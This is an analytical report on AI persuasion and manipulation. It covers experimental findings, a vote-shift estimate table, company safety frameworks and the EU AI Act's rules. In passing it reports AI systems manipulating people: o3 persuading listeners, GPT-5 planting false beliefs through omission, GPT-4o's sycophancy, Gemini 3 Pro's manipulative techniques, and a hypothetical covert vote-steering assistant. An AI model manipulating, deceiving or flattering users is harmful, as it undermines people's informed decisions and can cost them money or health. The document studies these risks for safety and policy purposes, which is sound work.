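If persuasion needs little theory of mind, a low score on a theory-of-mind test doesn't show that a model is unable to manipulate people. When o3 had to find out what its listener wanted, it did no better than chance at persuading a program, but it persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did. A developer who tested o3 only on the program would have concluded that it was a poor persuader, so safety tests have to measure a model's effect on people.

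Counting manipulative phrases is also a poor substitute for measuring a model's influence on people. Akbulut and colleagues had considered that such counts might predict this influence, which would let developers screen a model before release without recruiting participants, but their results don't support this. They still think the phrases are worth preventing, because even failed manipulation disregards a person's ability to decide. But training a model to stop appealing to guilt doesn't necessarily make it less influential.

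Limits on personal data may also achieve less than people expect. In the large British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the gain from personalisation was only about 4 percent of the typical shift in views. If the same holds elsewhere, banning that kind of personalisation would leave nearly all of the persuasive effect.

Manipulation is still one good reason to protect privacy, because personal data can help a manipulator choose whom to approach as well as what to say. For example, a fraudster with a list of recently widowed people may not need a better script. Persuasion experiments can't measure this advantage because the researchers decide who talks to the model.

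Safeguards that limit how much information an AI gives look more promising. AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its replies. But these limits would make an assistant less useful for other tasks, and anyone running their own copy of an open model could remove them. Checking a model's factual claims would keep it useful, but wouldn't stop it from selecting true facts that favour one side.

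### When knowing the listener helps

Knowing more about the listener could still make a persuasive model more persuasive. In the MindGames experiment where people had their own views, o3 won more than twice as often when it could see how the listener had answered survey questions about the issues at stake. Experiments have found much smaller gains from facts such as age and party. The difference makes sense because the survey answers concerned the decision the person was about to make.

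The result is fragile, though, because it rests on about 10 wins in 23 games without the survey answers and 17 in 18 with them. Moore and colleagues report that the difference is no longer significant when they relax their rules for excluding games. When people played assigned roles, the same kind of information helped o3 much less, and that gain could be due to chance. Other evidence conflicts too. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages written to suit a reader's psychological profile were clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

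MindGames also suggests that the danger would come from a model using what it already knows about a person. Once o3 had a description of the listener, it was good at choosing what to reveal, but it rarely obtained one by asking. An assistant that remembers a year of conversations might not need to ask. A low theory-of-mind score is therefore not reassuring, and a model getting better at using what it knows about a person would be more concerning. Researchers could measure this by comparing how much a model influences people with and without access to their real chat histories, used with their permission.

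Moore and colleagues suggest that tailored arguments matter most when the listener examines them closely. Many people judge a message by quick cues, such as how much evidence it seems to contain, and a long list of facts may be enough to persuade them. Moore and colleagues have not tested this. If they are right, modelling the listener would matter most for influencing a small number of careful people with power, such as a judge or a bank's head of risk. Experiments on paid online participants provide little evidence about such people.

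### Reach, attention and time

The eight-week covert experiment by Velez and colleagues found a very small effect, but a small effect on many people can add up to more than a large effect on a few. Suppose ten million people are about to vote. A campaign runs a chatbot that openly argues its case, and 100,000 of them talk to it. Three million use an everyday assistant that covertly argues for the same side. The table combines the effects Velez and colleagues estimated with the rate at which opinion shifts faded in the British study.

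| | Open chatbot | Covert assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who use it | 100,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Change in their vote, percentage points | 21 | 1 |
| Share of the effect left after a month | about 40 percent | no further fading assumed |
| Votes changed | about 8,400 | 30,000 |

The covert figure is very uncertain, since the true effect could be zero. Taken at face value, it is 0.3 percent of the electorate, and the open chatbot's figure is less than 0.1 percent. Effects of these sizes could decide a close election, but they are far from mass conversion. The open chatbot's reach is limited because few people want to spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with a campaign.

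In an election, the other side can run its own chatbot, and voters also hear from friends and the news. But when someone is making a private decision, such as whether to send money to an online suitor, there may be nobody arguing against it. Akbulut and colleagues found their largest effects in the finance task, though perhaps only because a conversation explained the two funds better than the cards did.

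Long relationships with a model could increase the risk further, but the evidence is thin. Akbulut and colleagues say they did not study companionship, romance, mental health, voice or the targeting of vulnerable people. Trust might build over months, but people might also learn to discount a model's advice, as some quiz takers did after noticing that Claude was wrong.

AI agents can influence people in a way that conversation experiments don't measure. An agent that shortlists flats or sorts email can change its user's decision by leaving something out, which gives the user no argument to examine. GPT-5 was better than people at giving simulated characters false beliefs in this way, though real people might grow suspicious.

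The same abilities can also protect people. Models can check large numbers of factual claims, as one did in the British study. Costello and colleagues (2024), cited by Moore and colleagues, used conversations with a model to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Anyone can ask a second assistant whether a message looks like fraud, but this helps only those who already have some doubt.

On balance, the evidence supports fears about the manipulation of individuals making private decisions more than fears about the manipulation of whole electorates. But the evidence on those individuals is also the weakest, because researchers can't ethically expose vulnerable people to serious harm.

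### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. At the highest risk level, a model could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests, according to the wording Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

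No published experiment comes close to showing that AI can get people to act against their own interests. The best evidence concerns average shifts of opinion and donations of a few pence, and most participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. A proper test would have to get people to act against their interests, and an ethics board would be unlikely to allow that unless the stakes were small and repayable.

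OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that version in April 2025. It no longer tracks persuasion, and doesn't list it as a category for research either. The framework concentrates on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it through measures it already had. Mowshowitz accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from testing for it.

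OpenAI's reasoning is consistent with its definition, since a shift in opinion doesn't kill anyone directly. But the definition leaves out the harms that AI persuasion seems most likely to cause, such as many separate losses of money or health. It also means no result in a persuasion experiment would trigger the framework's safeguards. The framework does have consequences for the abilities it covers. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra.

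Other developers have kept manipulation on their lists. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it next to cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets what it calls an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The framework's section on manipulation covers deliberate misuse, so it would not easily apply to a model that flatters people because of a training mistake, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

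For a model that reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind recommends a moderately strict level of protection against theft. Its reasons for not going further are that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than harm from some other abilities, and that society can defend itself. Both reasons are plausible for political campaigns but less convincing when a chatbot talks someone out of their savings in an afternoon.

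Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro against this threshold with 610 people, who either talked to a model or read cards. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures. It used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. The company concluded that the model was not near the alert threshold, a warning level below the main one, but did not publish a figure for that level.

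This experiment measures whether beliefs and small actions changed, which is only part of what the threshold describes. Somebody then has to judge whether such changes would cause severe harm across a population. The published results also come from people in Britain, who could sign a petition or donate to a cause. In the larger study by Akbulut and colleagues, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries showed a significant difference, and effects were greater in finance than in public policy. A low result on British political issues is therefore weak evidence about investment advice in India.

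A review on the Frontier Risk blog, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. This matters more because the framework lets Google DeepMind consider, when deciding whether to release a model, that rivals already offer an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the safety standard for the others.

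### The EU code of practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary code for general-purpose AI that companies can sign as a way of meeting their duties under the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore has to consider manipulation even if its own framework leaves it out.

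Signatories to the GPAI Code of Practice have to describe how each risk could arise in the real world, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The procedure for doing this is not settled for manipulation. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios at its third meeting.

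The code also requires tests to have external validity, meaning that their results must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company can support this by documenting how the test differs from real use. For manipulation, this list would be long, because existing experiments mostly use text, last minutes and pay participants for their attention.

The code's rules on serious incidents might provide some of the missing evidence. If a signatory learns or reasonably suspects that its model was directly or indirectly involved in a death, it must tell the authorities within 10 days. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. These reports could cover vulnerable users and long relationships with chatbots, which experiments leave out. They would not show how often harm occurs, because companies can report only the cases they hear about,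 and a chat log is seldom enough to prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

### The AI Act on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the aim or merely the effect. A separate ban covers exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

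A randomised experiment can estimate how many people would have decided differently without the AI. It can't ethically cause participants significant harm, which is one reason Akbulut and colleagues used a lower standard. A regulator investigating a real case may find obvious harm, but has no control group to show what the person would have done without the AI.

The ban also doesn't cover most of what the experiments found. A chatbot that gives a voter forty accurate but one-sided facts is probably persuading them lawfully. A companion app that uses a guilt trip to keep someone talking for another minute is manipulating them, but losing a minute is not significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, which a test based on significant harm can easily miss.

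A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more bans without relaxing these. The new bans cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both were due to come into force on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### Emotion recognition at work and in schools

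The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, unlike its ban on manipulation, does not require proof that the software influenced anyone or caused harm. Better scores on emotion tests would not make such software legal.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. Software that infers an employee's mood from the wording of emails seems to fall outside the ban. AgentScout (2026), a website that is not a reliable legal source, calls this a grey zone and reports that HR software vendors are moving into it. The ban covers the signals that models read least reliably and leaves out text, which they read best. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect people from intrusive and doubtful measurements of their bodies, but it does little to stop an employer from using a model's reading of someone's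 messages to pressure them.

Outside workplaces and schools, companies may use emotion recognition but must tell people they are doing so, as the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* explains. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk, which brings further duties such as risk management and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus postponed those duties for emotion recognition by 16 months, to December 2027, as the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Until then, a call centre in the EU that analyses its customers' voices for emotion has to tell them, but doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements.
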